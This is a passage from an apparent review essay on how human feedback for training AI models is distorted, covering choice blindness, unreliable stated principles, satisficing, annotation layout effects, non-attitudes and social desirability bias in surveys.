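If so, comparisons should work much better when the options include the style the person wants. Newer studies suggest this, but they rely mostly on simulated people. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) tests a tutoring system that offers answers in two of six teaching styles and learns from the student's choices, but the students are language models. In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), different simulated personas each preferred their own model, tuned only on comparisons, in all six tests. The human check had one annotator, who was one of the researchers. Tests on simulated people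 with fixed preferences can show that a method can find a style, but not whether real people would choose the style they write in.

Some work on personalisation assumes that people approve of what they demonstrate. *PrefReward* (2026) treats text that a user wrote, such as a product review, as the response the user wants from a model. Basu and colleagues questioned this assumption for cars, but it seems safer for reviews and emails. People send emails under their own names, so they have a reason to want the text to sound like them. Someone who demonstrates an answer to a medical question is more like the driver in the simulator, because they write as an expert for a worried patient. As a patient, the same expert might want a shorter, plainer answer.

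## What people say about their judgments, and how well it matches them

A doctor who writes long answers for patients but would want a short one as a patient could tell the developer so. An explanation in words can make explicit a preference that examples only suggest, provided the doctor knows what they want and the developer understands the explanation.

People give language feedback in three ways. A *reason* explains a choice they have made ("I picked the short answer because it was clear"). A *critique* comments on a single answer ("pravastatin doesn't belong in that list"). A *principle* states in advance what answers should generally be like ("accuracy comes before style"). To give a good reason, people have to know what influenced them. To give a critique, they only have to notice something and name it, while a principle requires them to predict how they will judge answers they haven't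 seen.

### Reasons given after a choice

Developers ask for reasons because a choice alone can have many explanations. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two chatbot answers politely ask what this means, and the annotator prefers the longer one. The annotator wrote that the other answer seemed snarky because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English. Without that explanation, a reader might assume the annotator liked the extra detail in the longer answer.

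An annotator's explanation is useful if it is correct, but people can be wrong about their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and they explained their choices by differences they thought they saw in the stockings.

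Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgments, so they explain their judgments with plausible theories. These explanations are right when the theories are. A pharmacist who says she rejected an answer because it got a drug name wrong is probably correct, since such errors do lead pharmacists to reject answers. An explanation is less trustworthy when the real influence is something people don't expect to affect them, such as which answer was on the right.

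Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed in 2005 that people will explain choices they didn't make. The researchers asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. People noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of cases, and many confidently explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for choice blindness in AI feedback. Fifty online annotators each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For half of the comparisons, they then saw their chosen answer by itself on a new page and were asked to justify it. In four cases per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Annotators did not object in 91% of these 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 missed all four swaps. The table shows what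 they wrote.

| Justification after a swap | Share of the 200 cases |
|---|---|
| Objected that this wasn't the answer they had chosen | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the rejected answer on the page | 21% |
| Wrote something too vague to match to either answer | 35.5% |

One annotator chose an answer that connected Lucifer's name "morning star" with the planet Venus. The page then displayed the rejected answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet. The annotator praised this answer as specific and accurate, citing its claim about how bright Lucifer is in the sky.

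Explanations can therefore sound convincing without describing why the person chose as they did. Undetected justifications were also similar to genuine ones in length and writing time, so developers couldn't use either to filter them out.

However, the 91% figure does not measure how often the choices themselves were wrong. The answers were swapped after the annotator had chosen, which does not happen in ordinary annotation. An annotator could choose for a good reason and then not reread a page that supposedly repeated their choice. Of the justifications given after an undetected swap, 111 were specific enough to match to one of the answers, and 62% of these fit the answer the annotator had originally chosen, so those annotators seem to have remembered something real about it.

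The pairs may also have been hard to tell apart. Annotators agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so many may have had no strong preference to remember. The page showed one answer without the other beside it, whereas professional annotation tools often show both together. Language models classified the justifications, though Wu reports checking all the classifications by hand.

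Wu concludes more broadly that annotators construct their preferences while answering, and also measures how much deliberately swapped labels damage reward models. The experiment with people doesn't show that their labels are wrong at rates close to those at which Wu swapped labels. Asking people to repeat their choices, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, is a better test.

People can also describe an impression correctly but miss what caused it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied this with PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored up to four chatbot answers to the same message. After each conversation, they rated their favourite answer on seven qualities, such as being factual, and said how much each quality had mattered to their choice.

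People tended to rate a quality as more important when they thought the answer had more of it (a standardised association of 0.55). Their importance ratings were barely related to measurable features of the text, such as length (below 0.03). So someone who says they chose an answer because it was factual probably did find it factual. But people also tended to see longer answers as more factual, so length may have contributed to that impression without their mentioning it. The 0.55 may overstate the association, because people gave both ratings together and may have tried to make them consistent.

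### Telling and showing

Language works better when people know exactly what they have to convey. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a game in which a learner collected coloured shapes, some of which won a point while others lost one. A teacher could see the value of each shape and, after each of ten rounds, either sent the learner messages or replayed the round as a demonstration. The rule for which shapes won points could be as simple as "blue objects are good" or as complicated as "filled pink and hollow blue objects are good."

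In the first experiment, 416 people worked in pairs, and learners then stated the value of all eight kinds of object. Those who had received messages did better, and their advantage grew as the rule became more complex. Learners who had watched demonstrations tended to infer a simpler rule than the real one, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.045). For example, someone who watches a teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that all triangles are good.

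A second experiment, with 568 people, hid the shapes and colours from some of the teachers, who could then see only where the good and bad objects were. This severely hurt teaching by message but not by demonstration. The teachers had to write messages like "top left the top 2 are negative", which don't help a learner in the next round, when the objects are in different places. Demonstrators could carry on as before, because most of them just collected as many points as possible.

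An earlier version of the game, by Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, shows how large this effect can be. Here are the learners' average final scores:

| | Teacher saw colours and shapes | Teacher saw only values |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played without any teacher also averaged 59, so messages from teachers who couldn't see the colours and shapes didn't help on average. People who could see the values themselves averaged 168, so even the best teaching left out a lot.

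People giving feedback to a chatbot may resemble the teacher who sees only values. They can tell that one answer is better, but if Nisbett and Wilson are right, they may not know which of its features made it better. The game doesn't test this, because the researchers chose its rules, which had nothing to do with the teachers' tastes. It does suggest that language feedback should work well when people can identify the error, as a pharmacist can with a wrong drug name, and less well when an answer just feels off.

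People giving critiques have the advantage of responding to something in front of them. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), ten people trained a robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan on a stove. In one condition, they watched two movements at a time and chose the better one. In the other, they watched one movement and typed a correction, such as "move farther from the stove". They gave feedback 20 times in each condition.

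People's survey scores for the method that used corrections were 23.9% higher on average. Each correction took 11.3% less time than a comparison, including the time spent typing. Nine of the ten participants found corrections time-efficient, while only one found comparisons time-efficient. However, eight found comparisons convenient, and six found corrections convenient.

Part of the time saved must come from watching one movement instead of two, and that saving would probably be smaller for short texts. The learning method also got several comparisons out of each correction, by assuming that "move farther from the stove" was a better suggestion than others the person could have made, such as "move faster". The study is good evidence that critiques can be efficient, but it doesn't show whether people's critiques and comparisons favoured different movements.

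### Principles and later choices

Before they talked to any chatbot, the people in PRISM rated how important the seven qualities were to them. Using 29,347 answers from 21 models, Chen and colleagues checked whether 1,396 people favored the qualities they had rated as important. The result depended on how the researchers measured the qualities.

The researchers first measured each quality by features of the text, such as the count of numbers and capitalised words for "factual and informative". For each standard deviation increase in the stated importance of a quality, the weight people gave to the matching feature rose by an average of 0.09 points on a 100-point scale, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers instead measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer, the rise was 0.93 points, clearly above zero. This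 rise vanished when they matched each stated priority with the wrong quality, so it didn't just reflect a general preference for better models.

People's principles therefore seem to be related to their judgments, but only weakly. By comparison, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, and nobody had rated the importance of length in advance. Some people mentioned length in their comments on the conversations. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight later. Their ranking of the seven general qualities didn't predict this.

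The principles also didn't help predict individual choices. A model that ignored differences between people correctly predicted which of two answers a person would score higher 65.8% of the time. Adding people's stated priorities improved accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points, and adding their comments on their other conversations improved it by 0.13. A better model of what people like in general improved accuracy by 1.11 points.

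People may still be following their own principles. Nearly everyone said that helpful and factual answers were important, with average ratings of about 90 out of 100. If everyone also rewards those qualities, each person's choices match their principles, but the principles don't distinguish one person from another.

People's stated preferences can also be the opposite of what they choose. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of AI help with emails, found a weak positive correlation between stated preferences and actual choices among people who felt comfortable with AI (0.113), but a negative one among those who didn't (−0.550). The results varied a lot between individuals, so the second figure is better treated as a warning than as a general estimate.

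More specific principles might do better. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected criteria for nearly 1,000 sensitive questions, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. About 1,000 people ranked four answers to a question, then rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. One criterion for the basic income question was that the answer should cite evidence from real trials.

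In a follow-up using 140 of these questions, 982 people each ranked answers to up to 20 questions. Each question had three answers, the crowd's earlier favourite and two rewrites of it. The researchers scored the same answers by the crowd's criteria. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, ordering about 75% of pairs correctly.

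The gap between 60% and 75% is unsurprising because people disagree, and averaging removes much of that disagreement. The scores combined criteria from many people, so neither figure measures how well one person's criteria predict that person's choices. Participants had also seen four answers before they wrote anything, so their criteria were partly reasons for a choice. One of the three answers in the follow-up was rewritten to follow the criteria, which gave the test a clearer contrast than ordinary answers might.

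OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a closer match between people's judgments and written principles, but the company had written the principles itself. About 1,000 people ranked answers, explained their rankings and rated criteria. A model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its chatbots should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and disagreed most often about political, sexual and graphic content.

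### Reasons and principles emphasise different things

People also mention different qualities depending on when someone asks. Bell and colleagues compared the reasons annotators gave for their choices in the HelpSteer2 dataset with what PRISM participants wrote, before using the chatbots, about how AI should behave. They calculated the share of texts that contained keywords for each theme.

| Theme | Reasons after a choice | Principles in advance |
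|---|---|---|
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Factual accuracy | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |

Different people were writing about different things, so this isn't a mode effect as defined earlier. Bell and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require any change in what people value. People seldom have a reason to mention safety when a chatbot already behaves safely, but they are much more likely to think of it when they imagine what AI could do wrong.

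In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, a language model proposes principles that could explain people's choices and keeps those that predict them best. Bell and colleagues compared a list of ten principles made this way with their own list, half of which came from annotators' reasons and half from what PRISM participants had written in advance. Of 51 people who saw both lists, 41 preferred Bell and colleagues' list for themselves, often because it covered safety, ethics or fairness.

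However, judging a list of principles is much like writing one, so people may approve of safety rules in both tasks and still pick the more direct answer in a comparison. The researchers also trained a small model on each list and gave both models 100 prompts that invited harmful answers. The model trained on the new list made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its answers, compared with 37% for the model trained on the other list. For rare dangers like these, principles stated in advance can provide guidance that everyday choices don't. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) had earlier trained a model on principles that the public contributed through an online platform.

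### The speaker's errors and the interpreter's

A developer can use a score directly, but a model usually has to interpret words before they can affect training. If a chatbot trained on someone's principles behaves in ways that person dislikes, the person may have misjudged what they want or described it badly, or their words may have been misinterpreted (*interpretation error*).

Keeping the interpreter the same while changing the text can separate these causes. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) did this with choices between lotteries. In the study, 267 people made 13 choices, wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them, and then made 13 new choices themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the new choices from different kinds of information.

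| What the AI received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

The same AI read both sets of instructions, so the gap between 71% and 73% must come from the text. The AI could follow a good description of someone's preferences, but people didn't write one, perhaps because they lacked insight into their choices or wrote too little. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's.

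GPT-5.4 predicted 74% of choices from instructions Claude had written and 71% from instructions it had written itself, which suggests that Claude's advantage doesn't come only from understanding its own writing best. The instructions added only six points to the 65% baseline, which is what the AI could guess about anyone, so they would look more informative than they were if accuracy were reported alone. These choices were about money, and the size of the gap may be quite different for chatbot answers.

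The reverse test keeps the text the same and changes the model that interprets it. Ellis and Huang gave each AI both the instructions and the choices, and looked at cases where the two led to different predictions. Claude's predictions matched the instructions in 67% of those cases, and GPT-5.4's in 49%. A person's written principles could therefore have more or less influence depending on which model reads them.

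Interpretation can fail even for simple remarks. In the robot study's simulated tests, where the researchers knew what each instruction meant, the model matched instructions to the right change in movement 83–85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Chen and colleagues used rules to find requests about length in people's comments, but the rules caught only about a fifth of those requests. Their weak results for text features may also be partly a failure of interpretation, since a count of numbers and capitalised words had almost no relation to whether people found an answer factual.

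A model's interpretation of written principles can also make them seem to match people's judgments better than they do. OpenAI notes that the model applying its Model Spec had already learned from human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the document. Some of its agreement with people may come from that earlier training. Having the same model rank the answers without the document would show how much of the 80% agreement comes from the principles.

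The most direct check is to ask the person. Suppose a pharmacist writes "accuracy comes first", and a model concludes that they would prefer the dense statin answer. If the pharmacist says they didn't mean that, the model has misread them. If they agree that it follows from their principle but still prefer the readable answer, their principle and their judgment conflict. People who accept a swapped answer as their own might also accept a wrong reading of their words, so it would be safer to offer the pharmacist several readings without saying which one the model chose.

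## How saving effort looks different in each channel

Choosing among several interpretations of one's own comment takes more effort than approving a single suggested one, and after fifty answers a person may just want to finish. Survey respondents similarly do a lot of thinking for little reward, so many of them satisfice, or settle for a good-enough answer.

People who satisfice shorten or skip some of the mental steps between reading a question and choosing a response, as Li (2025) summarises it in *Old Experience Helps*. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) set out an early version of the theory in *Satisficing*, and Jon Krosnick extended it in 1991. Under this theory, satisficing should become more common as a task gets harder and towards the end of a long session, and less common as people's ability and motivation rise.

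A pharmacist judging the statin answers has the ability to do it well but may lack the motivation by late afternoon. A crowd worker may be keen to do well but will find the same task much harder, because they have to look up which statins interact with grapefruit.

### The cheapest answer in each channel

The channel determines what a good-enough answer looks like, and so what it leaves behind in the data.

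| Channel | Easy way out | Sign in the data | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Give everything the same score | Identical scores down a list | The answers are equally good |
| Comparison | Call it a tie, or always click the same side | Many ties, or one side winning too often | The answers are close (this explains ties but not a favoured side, if the software shuffles the answers) |
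| Language | Write something that would fit any answer | Short, generic comments | There is little to criticise |
| Demonstration | Copy an existing answer or have a chatbot write one | Text that closely resembles the source | The person approves of that answer |

In comparisons, people may save effort by favouring one side. Krosnick and Alwin report a similar habit in surveys, where some people choose the first or last answer just because of its position when a question has no "don't know" option. For language, the theory predicts comments such as "clear and helpful", which could describe thousands of answers. Demonstrations take the most writing, so people should be most tempted to hand that work to a chatbot.

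These shortcuts do different kinds of damage. Suppose a pharmacist who works carefully would favour the dense statin answer 90% of the time in every channel, but now takes the easy way out on half of the items:

- When comparing, the pharmacist clicks the left-hand answer without reading. If the software shuffles the sides, the dense answer still wins 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% of the time.
- When rating, the pharmacist gives both answers a 5 on those items. The average gap between the scores halves, but the dense answer stays ahead.
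- When demonstrating, the pharmacist pastes in text from a chatbot that always writes short, readable answers. Only 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of the demonstrations are now dense.

Always clicking the same side or repeating the same score only weakens the signal, and more data can make up for that. Pasting in a chatbot's answer replaces the pharmacist's preference with the chatbot's. More demonstrations from the same person would add more of the chatbot's style, and a developer who trained on them would be imitating another model while believing they had expert data.

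Shuffling the sides helps only against shortcuts that ignore the content. A pharmacist who skims both answers and picks the more readable one would also bring the dense answer's share down to 45%. Skimming probably hurts the pharmacist's judgment of accuracy more than their judgment of readability, because it takes far more work to check a list of drugs than to notice that an answer is short.

### When people give everything the same score

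The best survey evidence on shortcuts in ratings comes from research on values. In the 1980 General Social Survey, interviewers asked 1,468 American adults about 13 qualities a child might have, such as honesty, obedience and curiosity. A randomly chosen third rated the importance of each quality on a five-point scale. The others gave a shortened ranking by picking the three most important qualities and the three least important, then the most important of the first three and the least important of the other three.

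Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, found that ratings and rankings put the qualities in a similar order on average but showed different patterns of variation between individuals. In *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a working paper on the same experiment, the orders of parents' average ratings and average rankings correlated at 0.966. However, the rankings placed parents on a line between valuing self-direction and valuing conformity, while in the ratings, parents who valued one also tended to value the other (a correlation of 0.68). Education, income and other background characteristics explained 44% of the variation along that line in the rankings and 27% in the ratings.

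The averages were similar across formats, but the way people traded one quality against another differed. A reward model has to learn these trade-offs, so a developer who looked only at the averages would miss the effect of format.

All 13 qualities are desirable, so rating them all very important is easy to do and easy to defend. Krosnick and Alwin found that 9.8% of those who rated the qualities gave all 13 the same score, and another 10.9% gave the same score to all but one or two. People with less education varied their scores less, as the theory predicts. Parents did not vary theirs more than people without children, although the topic should matter more to them. This result is a reason to doubt that annotators who care about a subject will take fewer shortcuts, though parenthood is a crude measure of interest.

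Undifferentiated ratings can hide a trade-off. Suppose 40 people give accuracy a 5 and readability a 3, and another 40 do the reverse. The two scores have a correlation of −1. Adding 20 people who give both a 5 weakens the correlation to −0.67.

Krosnick and Alwin tried removing such people from the real data. In a model that already allowed for a general tendency to give high or low scores, the correlation between valuing self-direction and valuing conformity was only −0.12 in the full sample. It was −0.47 after they dropped everyone who had given the same score to eight or more qualities. The association between education and self-direction also grew in size, from 0.15 to 0.35. The published version, *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1988), suggests that ranking may be the better way to measure values.

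This is good evidence that undifferentiated ratings matter, but the filter would have lowered the correlation even if everyone had answered carefully. Suppose the two values are unrelated, so that out of 100 people, 25 are high on both, 25 are low on both, and 50 are high on just one. If everyone answers sincerely and the filter drops half of the people whose two values are equal, the correlation falls from 0 to −0.33. This could explain some of the change from −0.12 to −0.47. The stronger association with education is slightly better evidence because education isn't calculated from the ratings, although keeping only people with strong contrasts can inflate that association too.

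Rankings also force a trade-off, since moving one quality up moves another down. If people ranked 13 qualities at random, the ranks of any two qualities would have a correlation of −1/12 on average. Someone who sincerely values everything equally cannot express that in a ranking. *Similarities Between Ranking and Rating Measures of Values Preferences*, a later Dutch study of work values, found a similar pair of respondent groups with both rankings and ratings, so the two formats don't always lead to different conclusions.

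Annotators who score a chatbot's answer on several qualities can save effort in the same way as the survey respondents. If they are tired and give an answer a 4 for everything, accuracy and readability will seem more closely related than they are, and a reward model will have trouble learning which of them people value. An annotator whose overall impression affects every score would have the same effect without saving any effort.

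### Splitting a task over several screens

Some shortcuts depend on the screen layout. Splitting a hate-speech task over two screens changes the labels, and *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) tested how far such effects carry into trained models. In the study, 917 crowd workers decided whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Each worker used one of five randomly assigned layouts, and each of the 3,000 tweets received three judgments per layout.

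| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

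The single screen gave the lowest rates of both labels. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. Some workers may have ticked one box and moved on, which they could not do when each label had its own screen.

When workers went through all their tweets twice, they used each label less often in the second round than in the first, by 4.6 points for offensive language and 1.7 points for hate speech. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have lowered the quality of the second round. They also describe an earlier experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues with a larger order effect, in which workers labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

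Saving effort would explain these results, but so would a change in standards. Someone who has just called a tweet offensive may feel that label is enough and keep the hate-speech label for worse cases. The experiments did not measure effort, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

The layout also affected models trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, separately on each layout's labels. For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) of 77.2%, while the others reached 79.2–80.2%. It did worst even when tested on single-screen labels. For hate speech, balanced accuracy ranged from 68.1%, for the layout that asked about offensive language first on each tweet, to 70.4%.

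In general, the models did no better on test labels from the layout they were trained on than on labels from the others. If each layout had given workers a different idea of what counts as offensive, each model should have done better on its own layout. The layouts may mostly have changed how readily workers applied a label. By contrast, the reward models that Bansal and colleagues trained did do better in their own format.

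Kern and colleagues left open whether layout also affects language models that label text. Li had three sizes of Llama 3.1 classify 816 biomedical papers by their main contribution. Changing the order of the options, or asking which contributions were *not* the main one, changed 5–25% of the labels, and the larger models were more stable. Li compares this to satisficing. But language models don't get tired, so when a human annotator's answer changes with the order of the options, that doesn't prove the annotator was saving effort.

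Kern and colleagues also expect more projects to have a model suggest labels for people to review, and warn that reviewers may rely too much on the suggestions. Edits have the same weakness, because leaving the draft alone takes the least work. A developer who treats every edit as a choice will take an unchanged draft as a sign that the person couldn't think of anything better.

### How much work each channel takes

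Fatigue matters most for people who find every click an effort. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) compared three ways for ten adults with paralysis to tell a kitchen robot how to behave. The participants watched videos of the robot fetching objects, then indicated how fast it should move, how often it should notify them and how far away it should stay. Everyone used all three methods, in varying order.

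| Method | What participants did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose a setting for each preference in seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
| Free language | Commented on each phase of the task by voice or text | 6 min 16 s |
| Comparisons | Chose between pairs of settings | Stopped at 30 min |

Participants had completed about 41 of the 153 comparisons in a full set when the researchers stopped them. At that rate, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours. Participants also reported a lower workload for free language than for comparisons on every measure, including mental demand, physical demand and frustration.

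The gap between free language and the questionnaire was much smaller. Participants found free language less demanding mentally and physically, but rated it slightly worse for effort and frustration. The researchers attribute those two results to one person, who had just finished the comparisons and was exhausted.

The study is convincing about how tiring 153 comparisons would be, but less informative about comparisons in general, because its method needs every possible pair. Methods that select the most informative pairs would need fewer. In other studies, typed corrections to a robot arm were only slightly quicker than comparisons, and the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* spent less than half as long on a comparison as on a checklist. Burden seems to depend at least as much on the number and difficulty of the judgments as on the channel.

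Low effort can also mean little information. The comments in the robot study ranged from 4 to 226 words and averaged 73, and a 4-word comment can't cover three preferences in much detail. The pipeline still turned every participant's comments into a complete set of rules, so a model had to fill the gaps. Participants mostly approved of the rules, but Shankar and colleagues did not test whether the three methods would have led to different robot behaviour, partly because the time limit left the comparison data incomplete.

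### People with no opinion to report

Shorter sessions and better pay could help people who have an opinion but don't make the effort to work it out, though they wouldn't do much for people who have no opinion. Researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a *non-attitude*. The idea goes back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that most people answer such questions from whatever ideas come to mind first.

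Non-attitudes can create patterns that look like real opinions. Krosnick and Alwin describe a case in which Americans said whether Russian leaders really wanted to get along with the United States, and whether Arab nations were working for a real peace with Israel. The two answers were strongly related. But the relation fell to zero when interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion and the researchers left out those who said no.

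Some people without an opinion make one up to be cooperative, while others who have an opinion say they don't to avoid explaining it, so it isn't obvious which answers to believe. A "no preference" button for annotators would have the same problem, because both people with no preference and people avoiding effort would click it. Without the button, a person with no opinion still has to choose an answer or a score, and the developer can't tell that choice from a real preference. Language feedback is the only channel in which annotators can always write "I don't mind either way".

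Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in PRISM's scores for chatbot answers and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful requests were from 0 to 100. They found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had judged, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. 19.9% of the PRISM pairs (136 of 683) and 35.7% of the PluriHarms pairs (240 of 673) were inconsistent.

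These percentages are hard to interpret. For PRISM, an appendix gives 54.9% at the same similarity threshold, based on about 44,000 pairs, and it's unclear how this fits with the 19.9%. More importantly, similar prompts can have different answers, and someone who gives a good answer 80 and a bad answer to the same question 40 is rating correctly. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs involved the same answer.

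PluriHarms has a similar problem. Its 673 judgments covered just seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers considered one prompt clearly more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. Their breakdown implies that in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the annotator had scored the more harmful prompt at least 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should.

The other three pairs are a better test, because the researchers judged the two prompts in each to be equivalent. Scores within a pair still differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One pair consisted of two differently worded questions about how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one annotator scored the first 100 and the second 0.

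In PRISM, one participant wrote "Hello", and the chatbot replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The participant scored this same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Those scores are unlikely to reflect a settled opinion of the greeting. They may not all be meaningless, though, since PRISM participants often saw several answers to a message together and could have scored the greeting relative to the others.

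The greeting was one of 44 cases in which a person scored identical exchanges with the same model at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues classified each case by its probable cause.

| Probable cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | The greeting |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
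| Confusion or inattention | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's question, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | A reply that agreed with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The 57% does not mean that most ratings are non-attitudes, because the researchers selected these 44 cases for their conflicting scores and don't say how many identical exchanges received similar scores. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could think of a plausible preference. They couldn't for greetings and thanks, so they counted all 18 of those cases as non-attitudes.

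Ghafouri and colleagues claim that 18.6% of the majority verdicts in PluriHarms flip without the most inconsistent annotators. They measured inconsistency by dividing the variance of each person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variance of a random selection of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings within a theme are no more alike than ratings picked at random.

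This measure may mistake a shortcut for consistency. An annotator who rated by topic alone, giving every prompt about self-harm a 95 and every prompt about privacy a 40, would look extremely consistent. An annotator who read closely and rated severe prompts higher than mild ones within each theme would look less so. Krosnick and Alwin treated a lack of variation as a sign of satisficing, but here, within a theme, it counts as a sign of a genuine preference. If some annotators gave high scores to anything on an alarming topic, that would also help explain why the "consistent" group rated prompts as more harmful on average.

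The 18.6% figure is uncertain. The appendix describes a simulation that took the majority verdict of five randomly drawn annotators. The verdict flipped on 17 prompts when the five came from the more consistent half of annotators instead of the full pool, and on 11 when they came from the less consistent half. It isn't clear how these counts lead to 18.6%. Splitting the annotators in half at random would also flip some verdicts, but the researchers don't report how many.

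Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that people weren't paying attention. They say the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and judge clear-cut items consistently. Inconsistency also varies with the wording of the prompt and the type of content, which they say random carelessness wouldn't fully explain.

The point about wording is somewhat convincing, because annotators rated one version of the reactor request 15 points more harmful on average than the other, and random clicking would not favour either version. The point about content is weaker, because 18 of the 44 cases were greetings or thanks, which people would probably read least carefully.

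An experiment could test whether inconsistent scores come from carelessness or from having no opinion. People would score the same items twice, with some paid more and others offered a "no preference" option. If they had been careless, higher pay should make their scores more consistent. If they had no opinion, higher pay should make little difference, and many of those offered the option would choose it, at least if they felt able to admit they had no view.

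## How the presence of an audience changes answers

People find it easier to admit that they have no view when nobody seems to be listening. They probably also find it easier to admit to bad grades, or to liking a chatbot's answer despite a mistake in it.

*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three motives for giving socially desirable answers. People may fear *material costs*, such as a fine or a lost job. They may care about their *social image*, which is what others think of them, or their *self-image*, which is what they think of themselves.

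Privacy should weaken the first two motives but not the third. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode*, an article on health research, supports this, reporting that deliberate attempts to make a good impression varied with whether people answered publicly or anonymously, while unintentional self-deception did not. So privacy would have done little to help the students in the driving simulator who mistook another style of driving for their own.

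### Answers checked against records

If people admit to more bad behaviour on the web than by telephone, the web answers may be more honest, but the difference alone doesn't prove it. To find out, researchers need to know what each person really did.

Records also help distinguish social desirability bias from carelessness. Careless people should make mistakes in both directions, whereas people who want to look good should mostly make flattering ones. In the studies that Bursztyn and colleagues reviewed, the mistakes were very lopsided. For example, 85% of Ugandan businesses that had evaded tax denied it, while honest taxpayers seldom claimed to be evaders. For respectable behaviour, such as voting, false claims were more common than false denials.

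Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, asked recent university graduates about their academic performance and checked the answers against the university's records. They randomly assigned each graduate to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web form. Graduates admitted poor performance most often on the web, where their answers were also more accurate than those given to an interviewer. The automated telephone system came in between.

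The automated system removes the interviewer but keeps the telephone, so its middle position suggests that the interviewer accounts for only part of the gap. Hearing a voice may affect answers even when nobody is there, or people on the telephone may worry about being overheard.

Bursztyn and colleagues describe a Norwegian experiment during the 2019 local elections that found a smaller effect. Researchers randomly assigned people to answer by telephone or on the web and checked their answers against the electoral records. By telephone, 4.2% falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8% on the web. In both modes, 0.3% wrongly said they hadn't voted. Hardly anyone risks punishment for not voting, which may be one reason the effect was much smaller than the effect on denials of tax evasion.

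### Sixty questions by telephone and on the web

Researchers can measure how much people's stated opinions change with the survey mode, even without records to check those opinions against. Pew Research Center's *From Telephone to the Web* (2015) reports an experiment in which 3,003 members of an American survey panel answered the same 60 questions. About half, chosen at random, spoke to an interviewer by telephone, and the rest filled in a web form. The two groups' answers differed by an average of 5.5 percentage points, with gaps from 0 to 18 points depending on the question.

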